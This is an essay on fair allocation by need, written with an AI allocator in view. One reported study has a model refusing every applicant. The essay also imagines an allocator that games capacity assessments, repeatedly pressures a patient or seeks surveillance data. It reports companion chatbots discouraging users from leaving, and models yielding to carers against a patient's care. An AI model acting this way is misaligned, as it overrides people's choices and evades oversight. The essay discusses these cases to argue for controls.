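| Least unmet need | Any split without waste | 900 in total | 100, 500 | 950, 0 |
| Weighted priority | 600, 0 | 400, 500 | Any split that gives Ana at least 100 | Depends on the split |

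Proportional shares treat need like desert, where someone who does twice the work should get twice the pay. But Ana starts out twice as badly off as Ben and still is after the food is divided, which is a strange result for a principle meant to respond to need. The principle also ignores how much the food helps each person. If Ana is ill and food helps her less, her 400 kcal may close only a fifth of her gap, while Ben's 200 kcal close two fifths of his.

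Equalizing the gaps no longer looks fairer when one person is hard to help. Suppose Ana is ill and absorbs only half of what she eats. She still gets all 600 kcal, which reduces her shortfall by only 300, although 500 would have fed Ben completely. She would get all of it even if she absorbed only a tenth. If she absorbed nothing, equalizing the gaps would mean throwing the food away, because gaps of 1,000 and 500 are closer to equal than gaps of 1,000 and 0. Philosophers call this levelling down. A designer can rule it out by telling the allocator to help the neediest person first and never to waste food, but Ana would still get everything as long as she absorbed any of it.

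Minimizing unmet need has the opposite fault. When both people absorb food equally well, giving Ana all 600 kcal and giving her only 100 count as equally good. When she is ill, the principle requires feeding Ben first and giving her what he can't use. The Stanford Encyclopedia says this is more like a principle of efficiency than one of justice, since feeding Ben doesn't make up for Ana's hunger. In a city, the people whose needs take the most resources to meet would tend to lose out, including many who are housebound or disabled.

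Weighted priority, which the philosopher Roger Crisp defended in 2002, is meant to account for both how needy people are and how much they can benefit. With a weight of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, Ana gets all the food if she is well, which leaves Ben needier than she is, because the weights stay fixed while the gaps change. If she is ill, each kcal does half as much for her but counts double, so the allocator has no reason to prefer one split to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's worked figures give Ana's calories half the weight of Ben's, which seems to be a slip.

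The designer could let the weights change as people eat. If each person's weight is always proportional to their remaining gap, both gaps end at 450 kcal when Ana is well. When she is ill, she gets 480 kcal and Ben gets 120, leaving gaps of 760 and 380. At that point another kcal would do equal weighted good for either of them, since half of 760 is 380. This seems a reasonable compromise. But if the weights were proportional to the *square* of the gap, Ana would get about 596 kcal and Ben almost nothing, and the idea of need gives no reason to prefer either formula.

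### Headaches and transplants

Weighted priority is a weighted sum, so enough trivial needs can outweigh a grave one. An allocator following it would refuse one person a kidney transplant if that relieved enough headaches. Crisp responds by adding a threshold, so that the allocator first considers only people whose needs are serious enough and turns to trivial needs if anything is left over. He accepts that where the threshold falls "is the key question any proponent of this view must answer".

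The threshold protects the transplant patient, but it reintroduces strict priority at one point on the scale, so it faces the same objection based on a series of slightly smaller harms. A fund that always has another serious case to treat will never help anyone below the threshold. People with headaches may accept this, but someone whose moderate arthritis falls just below the cutoff might think it unfair.

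Weighted priority can also treat equally needy people very differently. Suppose Rosa and eight of her neighbours have equally cold flats. Repairing Rosa's heating would cost £4,000, while repairing each neighbour's would cost £500. With £4,000 to spend, the allocator will repair the neighbours' heating. Most people would probably accept that once, because helping Rosa would leave the other eight cold. But if the allocator makes the same calculation every winter, and there is always somebody cheaper to help, Rosa will never get heating. A lottery would give her a chance, but it would sometimes heat one flat when the money could have heated eight.

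Nicole Hassoun proposed a variant in 2009, which she calls the effectiveness principle. The allocator ranks policies by how much weighted need each relieves, ranks them again by how many people each helps, and combines the two rankings into a final score. A policy therefore gets credit for helping more people even when the total relief is the same.

One argument for counting the people helped is that even a small amount of help shows someone respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that this is enough. An allocator could show respect by considering everyone's claim properly, even if some get nothing because others have stronger claims. Counting the people helped might be useful mainly as a check that the allocator hasn't overlooked anyone. It would also make the headache problem worse, because headaches are so common.

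Combining rankings creates another difficulty. Suppose the fund has two plans, and the allocator adds up each plan's rankings and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

| Plan | Weighted need relieved | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| Insulate ten freezing flats | 100 | 10 |
| Send fuel vouchers to 500 chilly homes | 80 | 500 |

Each plan ranks first on one measure and second on the other, so they tie. Suppose someone then suggests sending smaller vouchers to 400 homes, which would relieve 60 units of need. This plan is worse than the original voucher plan on both measures, but it pushes insulation down to third place for people helped, so the original vouchers win. If someone had instead suggested insulating only five flats, relieving 90 units, insulation would have won. Tolerances had a similar weakness, since a plan nobody wanted could change the choice between two others.

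The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no interpretation of distribution according to need is uniquely defensible when resources are scarce. There are good reasons to meet as many needs as possible with the money available and good reasons to treat similar people alike, and these aims can conflict. Even with a perfect list and a perfect measure of needs, a designer would still have to choose a rule for dividing resources.

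### When not everyone can survive

The best rule may also depend on how severe the shortage is. Suppose that Ana is well, only 300 kcal arrive, and anyone left more than 400 kcal short will die. Equalizing the gaps as far as possible means giving all the food to Ana, which leaves her 700 short and Ben 500 short, so both die. Giving Ben 100 would save him. If 700 kcal arrived, equalizing the gaps would save both, because giving 600 to Ana and 100 to Ben would leave each 400 short.

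Hospitals face this choice in triage, when they decide which patients to treat first. According to *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), an economics paper, they often give priority to the worst-off patients in normal times, but established practice in a crisis puts more weight on saving those most likely to survive. Italy's health system took this approach to intensive-care beds. According to the paper, allocation needs to be more efficient when overall welfare is low, and there is more room to help the worst-off as welfare rises.

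An allocator that followed this account would need a way to tell when a crisis had begun. The switch matters a great deal to someone like Ana, who would drop from first priority to last from one week to the next. An official who wanted to spend less on expensive cases would also be tempted to manipulate the switch by declaring that the crisis had never ended. Changing priorities gradually would avoid a sudden switch, but the designer would have to set the rate.

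### Needs without a bottom

Food is an unusually easy need to satisfy, since another 1,000 absorbed kcal would close Ana's gap. Medical needs may have no such limit. Dialysis and organ transplants are expensive, researchers keep inventing treatments, and doctors could nearly always do more to prolong or improve a life. Critics of distribution by need call this the problem of the bottomless pit. If every need creates a duty to meet it, taxpayers could never do enough, and the problem is far larger if people in other countries count too.

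The immediate danger for an allocator with a fixed budget is that one patient will use up the money, as boiler checks did under strict priority. This could happen if each extra £100,000 of treatment improved the patient's condition very slightly but never raised it to the threshold for good health.

Defenders of needs reply that a need can matter without overriding everything else. Its weight can depend on the relationship between the people involved, the resources available, and the burden that meeting it would place on others. This is a good reply to the claim that needs are absurdly demanding, but it makes need one consideration among several, and someone then has to say how heavy a burden is too heavy.

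Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, suggested that the state should provide the level of health insurance that most people would buy if they knew what treatments cost but not what illnesses they would have. They would have to weigh extra cover against everything else they could do with the money. They would presumably pay for cover that includes insulin, but might well decline to pay much more every year to cover a treatment that adds a week of life.

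This would limit the allocator's spending, and it seems fairer than letting the healthy decide what the sick may have. However, the limit comes from what people would choose, so it brings back preferences, although without rewarding anyone for already being well. The limit also depends on how people feel about risk. Someone with a rare and expensive illness could have a desperate need and get nothing, because most people wouldn't have insured against it.

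### Inequality above the minimum

Everybody's needs can be met in a very unequal society. Two cities might both have enough food, warmth and company for everyone, while people in one share the remaining wealth fairly evenly and a single family in the other owns nearly all of it. A needs-based objective with thresholds gives both cities the same perfect score. Amartya Sen objected in 1984 that concentrating on minimum requirements could soften people's opposition to inequality in general.

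Harry Frankfurt would not see this as a fault. He argues that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that a gap between the comfortable and the very rich isn't bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers two replies that don't depend on agreeing with him. In the world as it is, meeting everyone's basic needs may require a lot of redistribution from rich to poor. Societal needs can also rise with the general standard of living, which is why many definitions of poverty use a percentage of median income.

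The first reply is strong while many people lack necessities, but it doesn't apply to the two cities, where nobody does. The second applies more widely, though less widely than it may seem, because a relative threshold reflects the gap between the bottom and the middle and can miss almost any increase at the top. Suppose three households have incomes of 10, 20 and 30, and the poverty line is 60% of the median, or 12. If the richest household's income rises to 300, the median is still 20 and the poverty line is still 12.

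How much an objective needs to address inequality among people who have enough depends on what the system controls. A hardship fund's objective can safely ignore this inequality because the fund has no surplus to share out. A system that set a city's rents and taxes would have to decide who gets the surplus. Its designer would need to add a separate principle for dividing it, because otherwise the system could let one family keep it all.

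### How language models rank needs

Early tests of how language models divide things give designers little reason to leave these choices to such models, even though their training data includes plenty of writing about fairness.

*PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to Maslow. It contains 3,700 cases modelled on the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border inspector in a dystopia. Each applicant has incomplete documents and a reason for wanting to enter that falls under one of Clayton Alderfer's three categories of need: existence, relatedness or growth. One applicant is starving after a drought, another hopes to find a lost mentor, and a third, a programmer, wants to present work at a technology summit.

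In the first main test, six models considered 300 applicants one at a time. The instructions warned of severe consequences for admitting people without proper papers, but allowed the inspector to make a very limited number of exceptions on moral grounds. These are the approvals out of 100 for each kind of need:

| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
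| Qwen3-14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Claude-3.7-sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the models approved relatedness cases least often, although Alderfer and Maslow both treat relationships as a more basic need than personal growth. The models may have been partly responding to applicants' usefulness, since a skilled programmer offers the country something that a person looking for an old mentor doesn't. Llama-3.1-8B appears to reverse the whole order, mostly because it gave no usable answer in 13 of the existence cases. It denied only four existence applicants, compared with seven for relatedness and three for growth.

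In the second main test, each model had to admit one of three applicants, each with a different kind of need. Over 100 sets of applicants, GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.7-sonnet and Qwen3-14B favoured those with existence needs, while Gemini-2.0-flash and the two Llama models spread their choices more evenly. The differences were significant for all nine pairs of models from different groups and for none of the six pairs from the same group. A city's choice of model could therefore determine whether hungry applicants are given priority.

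Claude-3.7-sonnet's decisions, for example, depended heavily on the question. It rejected everyone when it assessed people one at a time, but gave priority to existence needs when it had to admit someone. The first test alone would not have shown an official how the model ranks needs.

Myung and colleagues also added a line stating the applicant's gender, race or religion. Llama-4-Maverick became less likely to approve applicants from most groups, and its approvals fell most for Black, Asian and Hindu applicants. GPT-4o-mini became more likely to approve applicants from most groups in the relatedness and growth cases. Religion doesn't determine how hungry someone is, so a system that allocates by need should give the same answer with or without that line.

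The test has limits, some of which Myung and colleagues acknowledge. It is set at a border post in a dystopia, so the results may not reflect the models' priorities in ordinary situations, and yes-or-no answers don't show how close a decision was. Myung and colleagues compare the models with the order that Alderfer's theory implies, but they didn't ask people to judge the same cases. Alderfer was describing what motivates people, so a model that departs from his order hasn't necessarily made a moral mistake.

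### A simple rule that beat 20 models

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models divide work over a long series of decisions. Each model played the mayor of a small town and handed out tasks, such as maths problems, to 12 residents, which were smaller language models of varying ability. A resident earned a commission for every task, whether or not the answer was right, so the mayor had to choose between giving most of the work to the most able residents and spreading it more evenly.

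The benchmark scores the result as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{Gini}) \times \text{ROI}$$

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally tasks are divided among residents. It is 0 if everyone receives the same number and approaches 1 if one resident receives them all. Return on investment (ROI) is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | ROI | Score |
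|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the residents with the best ROI | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Only five of the 20 models beat random choice, and none beat either of the two rules. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards efficiency at the expense of equality. All the models divided the work less equally than random choice would have, but they weren't especially efficient either, since none achieved an ROI above 70, while a simple rule reached 122. Some models kept giving work to residents with impressive initial test scores, even when other residents were producing better results.

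The ranking depends on the formula. Because the formula multiplies equality by ROI, halving equality while doubling ROI leaves the score unchanged. If the formula squared ROI, the efficiency rule would score far higher than the fairness rule.

Small changes to the instructions also changed how the mayors behaved. Promising rewards for an equal distribution, or threatening penalties for an unequal one, raised the equality measure by an average of 0.08 in the ten models given these instructions and lowered average ROI by six or seven points. When Shi and colleagues limited explanations to one sentence, most models shared the work less equally. Kimi-K2's equality measure, for example, fell from about 0.64 to 0.51. It would be worrying if the length of an allocator's explanations affected who got help.

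"Welfare" in this benchmark means the number of tasks received, and the residents have no needs. This kind of equality would give Ana and Ben 300 kcal each and leave gaps of 700 and 200 kcal. A model could score very well on equality and still be very bad at distributing according to need. The benchmark still gives some support for writing the sharing rule explicitly. If a city knows which rule it wants, a few lines of ordinary code will follow it more reliably than these models did, and a language model could collect the facts.

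### Newer tests

Studies published in 2026 come close to testing how models distribute resources according to need, but don't test it directly. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, gave it a share, and asked whether the share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases. GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent model, agreed with its human counterparts 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

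Han and colleagues found that the models were stricter than people about what counts as a fair share. The models were also more selfish in one respect, since they almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, whereas people sometimes did. But the study's standards of fairness concern how much each pirate values the items. Han and colleagues deliberately left out standards that depend on need, so a starving pirate would be entitled to no more than the others.

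*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers need. It tested 11 models, the best known of which date from 2024 and 2025, on 208 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. An option might serve the patient's health, respect the patient's choice, avoid harm, or promote justice. When one option represented justice, the models chose it between 57% and 70% of the time. In most of these choices they favoured what the study calls equality, and they gave priority to the sickest less often.

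Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond too little to how ill people are. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. In the dilemmas, justice conflicted with another value, such as the patient's autonomy, so the models weren't choosing between equal shares and shares according to need. And "equality" here includes the concern that a $2-million-a-year treatment takes up too much of a limited budget, which is close to the worry about bottomless pits. Someone who cared a lot about meeting needs could share that concern, because the same money might treat many other sick people.

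The choices were also strongly associated with who was making the decision. Zhao and colleagues found that, for OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But they didn't give the models the same case with different decision-makers, so part of this difference may come from the kinds of cases that committees and individuals face.

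*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) raises the question of whether it matters how a need arose. It describes two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health through a habit such as drinking or smoking. Twelve models and a group of human participants held this patient responsible for the habit to almost the same degree, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose at random. Letting the models reason for longer didn't bring their choices closer to people's.

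Luck egalitarians would agree with the human participants. They hold that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices, so they distinguish an inherited kidney disease from one caused by drinking. Elizabeth Anderson criticized this view as harsh because it abandons people who have been careless. On a purely needs-based view, two equally ill patients have equal claims, and a lottery is a sensible way to choose between them. The models' answers fit that view, but Hosseini and colleagues didn't vary how ill the patients were, so it isn't clear whether the models would still have chosen a lottery if one patient had been in much greater need.

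Someone could easily test for this by telling a model that Ana absorbs half of what she eats and asking it to divide the 600 kcal. A model that equalized gaps would give her all 600, one that used changing weights would give her 480, and one that minimized unmet need would give her 100. Repeating the question with medicine or heating would show whether the model was following a principle or reacting to the details of the story.

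Whatever the principle, the allocator must be able to judge who is needier without contradicting itself. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested this using records of homeless people in St. Louis who had answered versions of the VI-SPDAT, along with records of emergency patients. They asked three small language models to compare cases two at a time, then combined the answers into a ranking. A judge contradicts itself if it puts Rosa ahead of Tom, Tom ahead of Ana, and Ana ahead of Rosa. The coefficient of consistency measures how often this happens:

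$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here *T* is the number of circular groups of three and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Among 30 people there are 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circular, so a ζ of 0.9 means that 112 are circular. Each circular group makes somebody's place in the queue depend partly on how the software happens to resolve it.

Pokharel and colleagues also ran the whole process twice and compared the rankings. The Llama model's judgments contradicted each other least in all four sets of records. The Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs, even though its judgments contradicted each other most in three of the four sets. A city that checked only one of these measures could choose the wrong model. All three models are small, because the researchers ran them on their own computers to protect sensitive data, and larger models may be more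 consistent. Even a consistent model could be unfair, for example by always ranking Tom last.

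## When people choose against their needs

Even if an allocator could identify everyone's needs exactly, some people would want something else. In 1986 the philosopher James Griffin described a group of scholars who can have either a library extension or exercise equipment that would improve their health, and who prefer the extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the equipment can count as a need, whereas the extension is only an informed desire because it depends on aims peculiar to scholars.

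Written out in steps, Griffin's argument is roughly this:

1. The equipment meets a need and the library doesn't.
2. If needs always outrank wishes, whoever is paying ought to provide the equipment.
3. The scholars understand both options and value the library more, and only their own well-being is at stake.
4. In a case like that, nobody has a duty to give people the thing they value less.
5. So needs don't always outrank informed wishes.

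One reply is to reject step 1. Everybody needs exercise, but the equipment is only a satisfier, and the scholars could go for walks instead. The equipment isn't a vital need by Wiggins's tests, because plenty of other things would do. This reply answers the example, but the same argument can be made with a more serious need. An elderly scholar might turn down an operation that would give her two more years of life, because recovering from it would use up the months in which she could finish her book. The operation is vital by all of Wiggins's tests, but she still may not be making a mistake by refusing it.

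Griffin's example also treats the scholars as one person. If one of them has heart disease and can't walk far, her colleagues may want the library when she doesn't. Choosing the library would then put other people's wishes above her need, which is much harder to defend.

Another reply is that choosing for oneself is also a need. A funder who overrules the scholars would then protect one need at the expense of another. But autonomy in Doyal and Gough's sense is only the competence to choose, which the scholars keep even if they get a rowing machine instead of a reading room. If autonomy instead means getting what one chooses, every preference becomes a need, and the objective becomes preference satisfaction again. An intermediate position is that people need control over the decisions that shape their lives. A designer who adopts it has to specify which decisions those are and how much health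 a person may lose to keep that control.

For an allocator, the most useful reply is that needs create duties for the provider but not for the recipient. The scholars' need for exercise may oblige a funder to offer equipment, but the scholars don't have to accept it. Whether the funder then owes them a library is a separate question, and T. M. Scanlon gave a reason in 1975 to think it doesn't. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He may care more about the monument than about food, but he has a weaker claim to other people's help in building it than in getting enough to eat.

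On this view, the hardship fund owes Rosa a warm flat but not the train fares to see her daughter, and it can't make her turn the heating on. If it pays the heating grant in cash, however, she can spend the money on the fares instead. How far she can choose against her needs therefore depends on whether the fund pays her or the gas company.

Fardell (2020), in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, doubts that Griffin's theory can do without needs. Griffin assumes that needs are what people aim at simply as normal human beings, and that they choose everything else as individuals. But he also says it is odd to think that people choose their deepest personal values, since "generally they choose us". For a scholar who has built her life around research, the library may then be what Fardell later called a personal need, in which case she would be choosing between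 two needs. That doesn't strengthen her claim on the funder, because personal needs don't automatically place a duty on anyone else.

### Paternalism and government power

A funder that insisted on the exercise equipment would be acting paternalistically, overriding people's choices for their own good. Critics think distribution by need tends to lead to this. To treat everyone alike, an outside agency has to decide what each person needs, and it will sometimes be wrong. Even when it's right, people may weigh their needs differently against other things they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a worry that people who receive what an agency thinks they need may become dependent and stop trying to look after themselves. This seems less of a problem for basic needs, since someone without food or heating usually already depends on relatives or a landlord.

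In 1963 the political theorist Kenneth Minogue warned that claims of need could justify expanding government indefinitely at the expense of individual freedom. He argued that the word "need" sounds urgent because people need food to survive, and that it keeps this urgency when politicians apply it to full employment or central planning. People can also need things without knowing it, as children do, so an expert on needs can overrule what adults say they want. And when a need is general, like the need for shelter, whoever meets it decides the details, such as what kind of house people get.

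Minogue also accused defenders of needs of fallaciously concluding that food is more important than music because an orchestra can't exist without food. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, and his objection counts against the idea that food comes first because it makes everything else possible. But a designer who puts food first because starvation is a grave harm doesn't rely on that inference.

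A short list of needs and a fixed budget would limit the growth that Minogue feared. His warning still seems more serious for an AI allocator than for the governments he had in mind, which couldn't afford to have officials check what every household ate. A system with access to meter readings, shopping records and medical notes could check everyone's diet every day, and the objective of meeting needs would give it a reason to seek that access. Preferences aren't obviously safer in this respect, because a system that tried to satisfy all of them could use even more data.

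### Letting people define their own needs

Braybrooke, and Doyal and Gough, reply that a theory of needs doesn't have to be paternalistic. In their procedures, people in need help decide what counts as a need. A city could do the same by letting residents help write the list of needs, choose the satisfiers and set the thresholds.

Their help matters most where the list becomes specific. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, which discusses Doyal and Gough's book of the same name, uses Aristotle as an example. Few people would dispute that everyone needs whatever is necessary for existence and a good life. But if Aristotle had gone into detail, he might have said that male citizens need good meat, wine and leisure, and listed quite different needs for women and slaves. A precise list is likely to contain its writers' prejudices, which broad headings avoid.

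Someone who takes part in a decision can still be outvoted. Tom might sit on the city's panel, argue that company isn't a need, and lose the vote. The list would be less paternalistic toward residents as a group but just as paternalistic toward Tom, who would still need a right to refuse what is on it.

If an AI system ran the fund, the procedure would also have to limit the power that Watkins and Human attribute to whoever defines needs. They describe a range of possible systems, from those that merely meet people's stated desires to those that help with needs people may be unaware of. They also cite McLeod's doubts about whether people can know their own needs at all. The more a system deals in needs that people don't recognize, the less anyone can check its judgement by asking them. Adequate control would probably require at least these conditions:

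- The allocator doesn't revise the list. It would have a reason to drop whatever was hardest to provide.
- Somebody else runs the consultation, because a system that words the questions and summarizes thousands of answers could change the result without falsifying anything.
- Tom can see what the allocator has recorded about his needs and dispute it before the decision, and the person who hears the dispute can change the record.
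- The records preserve disagreements. Watkins and Human think a needs-aware system should take them into account, and an average would hide them.
- Where possible, the allocator offers options. A choice between a lunch club, a weekly visitor and a bus pass leaves more of the power with Tom.

Many of the neediest people can't speak for themselves, so relatives or carers do it for them. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how language models respond to carers, using 450 cases from eldercare, pediatrics and veterinary care. The researchers kept the facts about the patient fixed and varied the carer's preferences and persona. When the carer favoured a clinically worse option, models switched to recommending inappropriate care substantially more often than ordinary drift in a conversation could explain. In matched comparisons, whether the patient or the carer had expressed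 the preference made little overall difference.

Whether the patient or a carer refuses treatment ought to matter, because a patient risks her own health while a carer risks someone else's. The failures also accumulated over several turns of conversation, so a persistent nephew might talk an allocator out of providing the care his uncle needs. The test scores answers by clinical standards, though, and a real carer may sometimes be passing on what the patient would have wanted.

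### Needs met and opportunities open

Amartya Sen thought the concept of need was part of the problem, and his alternative largely replaced it in international development policy from the late 1980s. Sen distinguished functionings, which are the things a person does or is, from capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be those things. Someone who is fasting and someone who can't afford food may eat equally little, but only the one fasting has the capability to be well nourished. Sen's approach emphasizes capabilities because a concern for functionings alone might justify forcing people to eat healthily.

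Fardell finds three complaints in Sen's criticism of needs. The first is that needs are only means, and fairly minimal ones. The second is that focusing on needs treats people as passive recipients. The third is that this focus leaves out how differently people can turn the same resources into a life they value, as when one person's body requires more food than another's.

Fardell thinks these complaints apply only to a caricature of the concept of need. Early defenders of basic needs included non-material ones such as employment, and Soran Reader argued in 2006 that things other than commodities can satisfy needs. Something can also be necessary as part of a good life, as friendship may be, and not only as a means to one. People need to do things that nobody can do for them, and they need the freedom to do them. The concept also allows different people to need different things.

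Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach comes especially close to a theory of needs. She lists ten central capabilities that people must have to live with dignity, and holds that more of one can't make up for the lack of another. Fardell replies that if nothing else will do as well, people need these capabilities, whatever Nussbaum calls them. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit adapted her list and discussed it with people who knew disadvantage firsthand, some of whom found it easier to talk about basic needs.

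Capabilities also lack the moral force of needs. Being able to buy a sports car is a capability, but nobody has a duty to provide it. To decide which capabilities matter, Sen and Nussbaum have to work out what people can't do without, which amounts to listing needs. Fardell concludes that the two concepts overlap and can complement each other, and this seems right.

They would still make quite different objectives. Let *S* be the set of outcomes open to Rosa and *x*\* the one she chooses, and let *m* with subscript *i* be 1 if an outcome meets need *i* and 0 if it doesn't. An allocator could count the needs she meets, the needs she could meet taken one at a time, or the most she could meet together:

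$$N = \sum_i m_i(x^*) \qquad O_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i \max_{x \in S} m_i(x) \qquad O_{\text{together}} = \max_{x \in S} \sum_i m_i(x)$$

If warmth and seeing her daughter each cost £300 for the winter, and only these two needs count, the scores are:

| Rosa's choice | Needs met | Opportunities, counted separately | Opportunities, counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has £300, spends it on heating | 1 | 2 | 1 |
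| Has £300, spends it on a painting | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Has £600, spends it on heating and fares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If Rosa's opportunities are counted separately, she already has all of them at £300, even though she can't be warm and see her daughter in the same winter. An allocator that scored her this way would give her nothing more. Fardell notes that Sen's early work used "capability" for the whole set of functionings open to a person, and that usage makes the mistake easier to avoid.

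The objectives also create different incentives. An allocator scored on needs met has a reason to press Tom to attend the lunch club. One scored on opportunities can stop once the club has a place for him, even if no bus goes there. Attendance records don't show whether Tom turned down the place or couldn't get there, so the designer would have to test whether opportunities are real, perhaps by arranging transport and seeing whether more people come.

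The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a sensible needs policy can offer people the means to meet their needs and leave the choice to them. That would remove much of the difference from a capabilities approach, but the designer would have to change the score as well as the policy. If the score still counted needs met, the allocator could raise it by making refusal difficult.

### A patient who refuses treatment

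Grace is 70 and has kidney failure. She understands that dialysis could give her five more years, and that without it she will probably die within weeks. She refuses it because she doesn't want to spend much of those five years attached to a machine. Nobody doubts that she is competent to decide.

| What the objective counts | If Grace refuses | If the allocator gets her treated anyway |
|---|---|---|
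| Needs met today | Health is unmet | Health is met, and autonomy may not be |
| Opportunities open today | Treatment is still open to her | She has lost the option of refusing |
| Needs met over five years | None after her death | Most of them, in most years |
| Opportunities open over five years | None after her death | Most of them, in most years |

Over a single day, counting needs probably favours treatment, while counting opportunities favours leaving the decision to Grace. Over five years, both favour treatment, because someone who has died has no needs met and no opportunities open. Adding autonomy to the list of needs gives Grace's choice only limited protection, since one forced decision now could preserve years in which she makes all her other decisions. Leaving the dead out of the count would again reward the allocator for letting the neediest die.

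So neither objective protects Grace's refusal, and the designer has to add a rule that the allocator may not break for a better score. English law has such a rule, under which a competent adult may refuse treatment even if the refusal will lead to death. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that the person lacks capacity. Assessors ask whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. An allocator scored on survival could raise its score by finding that Grace fails one of these tests, so somebody with no stake in the result should assess her.

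The rule would also have to limit persuasion, or the allocator could bring up dialysis every morning until she gave in. The allocator could reasonably tell her once about ways to make treatment more bearable, such as home dialysis, and keep a place available in case she changes her mind.

Laukkonen and colleagues ask more generally when an AI system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. They say these questions have no purely technical answer. A rule about competent refusal gives a fairly clear answer for medical treatment, where courts and doctors have had decades to work it out. For an allocator that deals with loneliness or diet, somebody would still have to decide when a refusal is final.

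### Wanting only what one can get

The strongest reason not to defer to every choice is that people's preferences adapt to deprivation. This is a problem for the capability approach too, because an opportunity doesn't help someone who has learned not to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics accuse capability theorists of "freedom fetishism", though it adds that these theorists count achieved functionings as well as capabilities. In its example, a village gets clean water for the first time, and there is no reason to keep the old polluted well open just so that the villagers can choose between the two.

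The well is an easy case, because nobody values dirty water for its own sake. Tom's case is harder. He says he is used to being alone, which could mean that he gave up on company after years without it, or that he discovered he likes solitude. A preference can be adaptive without being mistaken. A climber who loses a leg and takes up chess has fitted his wishes to what he can get, and most people would admire him for it.

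An allocator could look for evidence of whether Tom ever had a fair chance of good company, whether he still refuses after trying the lunch club for a month, and whether he would stand by his preference if he saw how he came to have it. But the trial might change Tom as well as inform him. If a month of arranged lunches gave him a taste for company, that taste wouldn't clearly be more his own than the taste for solitude it replaced.

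Another problem with discounting choices on these grounds is that the allocator would give the least weight to the choices of the poorest and most isolated people, because deprivation is what makes preferences adapt. The best response is probably to treat adaptive preferences as a reason to offer more, and only rarely as a reason to override a refusal. An allocator that doesn't take a small request as proof of a small need can offer Tom more than he asked for, and he can still say no. This fixes most of the problems with allocating by request.

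If Grace refuses dialysis because her family has always treated her as a burden, the allocator can offer help that her family doesn't have to provide and ask her again. If she still refuses, it should accept her answer, even though her upbringing may have shaped it.

### Company from a chatbot

Sometimes the system that serves a person causes the adaptation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a lasting relationship with an AI system can change what a person wants and how they judge the system. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with people's goals while allowing for this mutual influence.

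They fear "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that bring it a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, but harm the user's psychological well-being. They report, for example, that Replika's companion chatbots have discouraged users from deleting the app. Nobody has to intend such behaviour, because training a system for users' approval can produce flattery as a by-product.

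A hardship fund might well give Tom a companion chatbot, since it would cost much less than a visitor. Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that can arise within one person and relate each to a need in self-determination theory. The right-hand column applies these conflicts to Tom.

| Conflict | Need | How it might affect Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Present self against future self | Competence | The chatbot fills in all his forms, and he forgets how to do it |
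| His own choices against the system's influence | Autonomy | He is fond of the chatbot, so he takes its advice too readily |
| AI companionship against human ties | Relatedness | He is less lonely in the evenings and stops going to the lunch club |

It is unclear how likely this is. Kirk and colleagues only review other people's research. Some users say that companion chatbots relieve their loneliness, but some studies link social chatbots to addiction and depression in some people. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to a chatbot, so finding that heavy users are lonely wouldn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. The chatbot could still start a cycle in which Tom relies on it more and on people less.

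Whether the chatbot meets Tom's need depends on how the designer defines that need. Kirk and colleagues describe relatedness as the *experience* of belonging and feeling connected, and think a chatbot may satisfy it in some ways. If Tom needs people who care about him, the chatbot can't meet the need any more than a hired actor could. Under the definition based on experience, a fund short of money could stop paying for visitors and still report that nobody lacked company.

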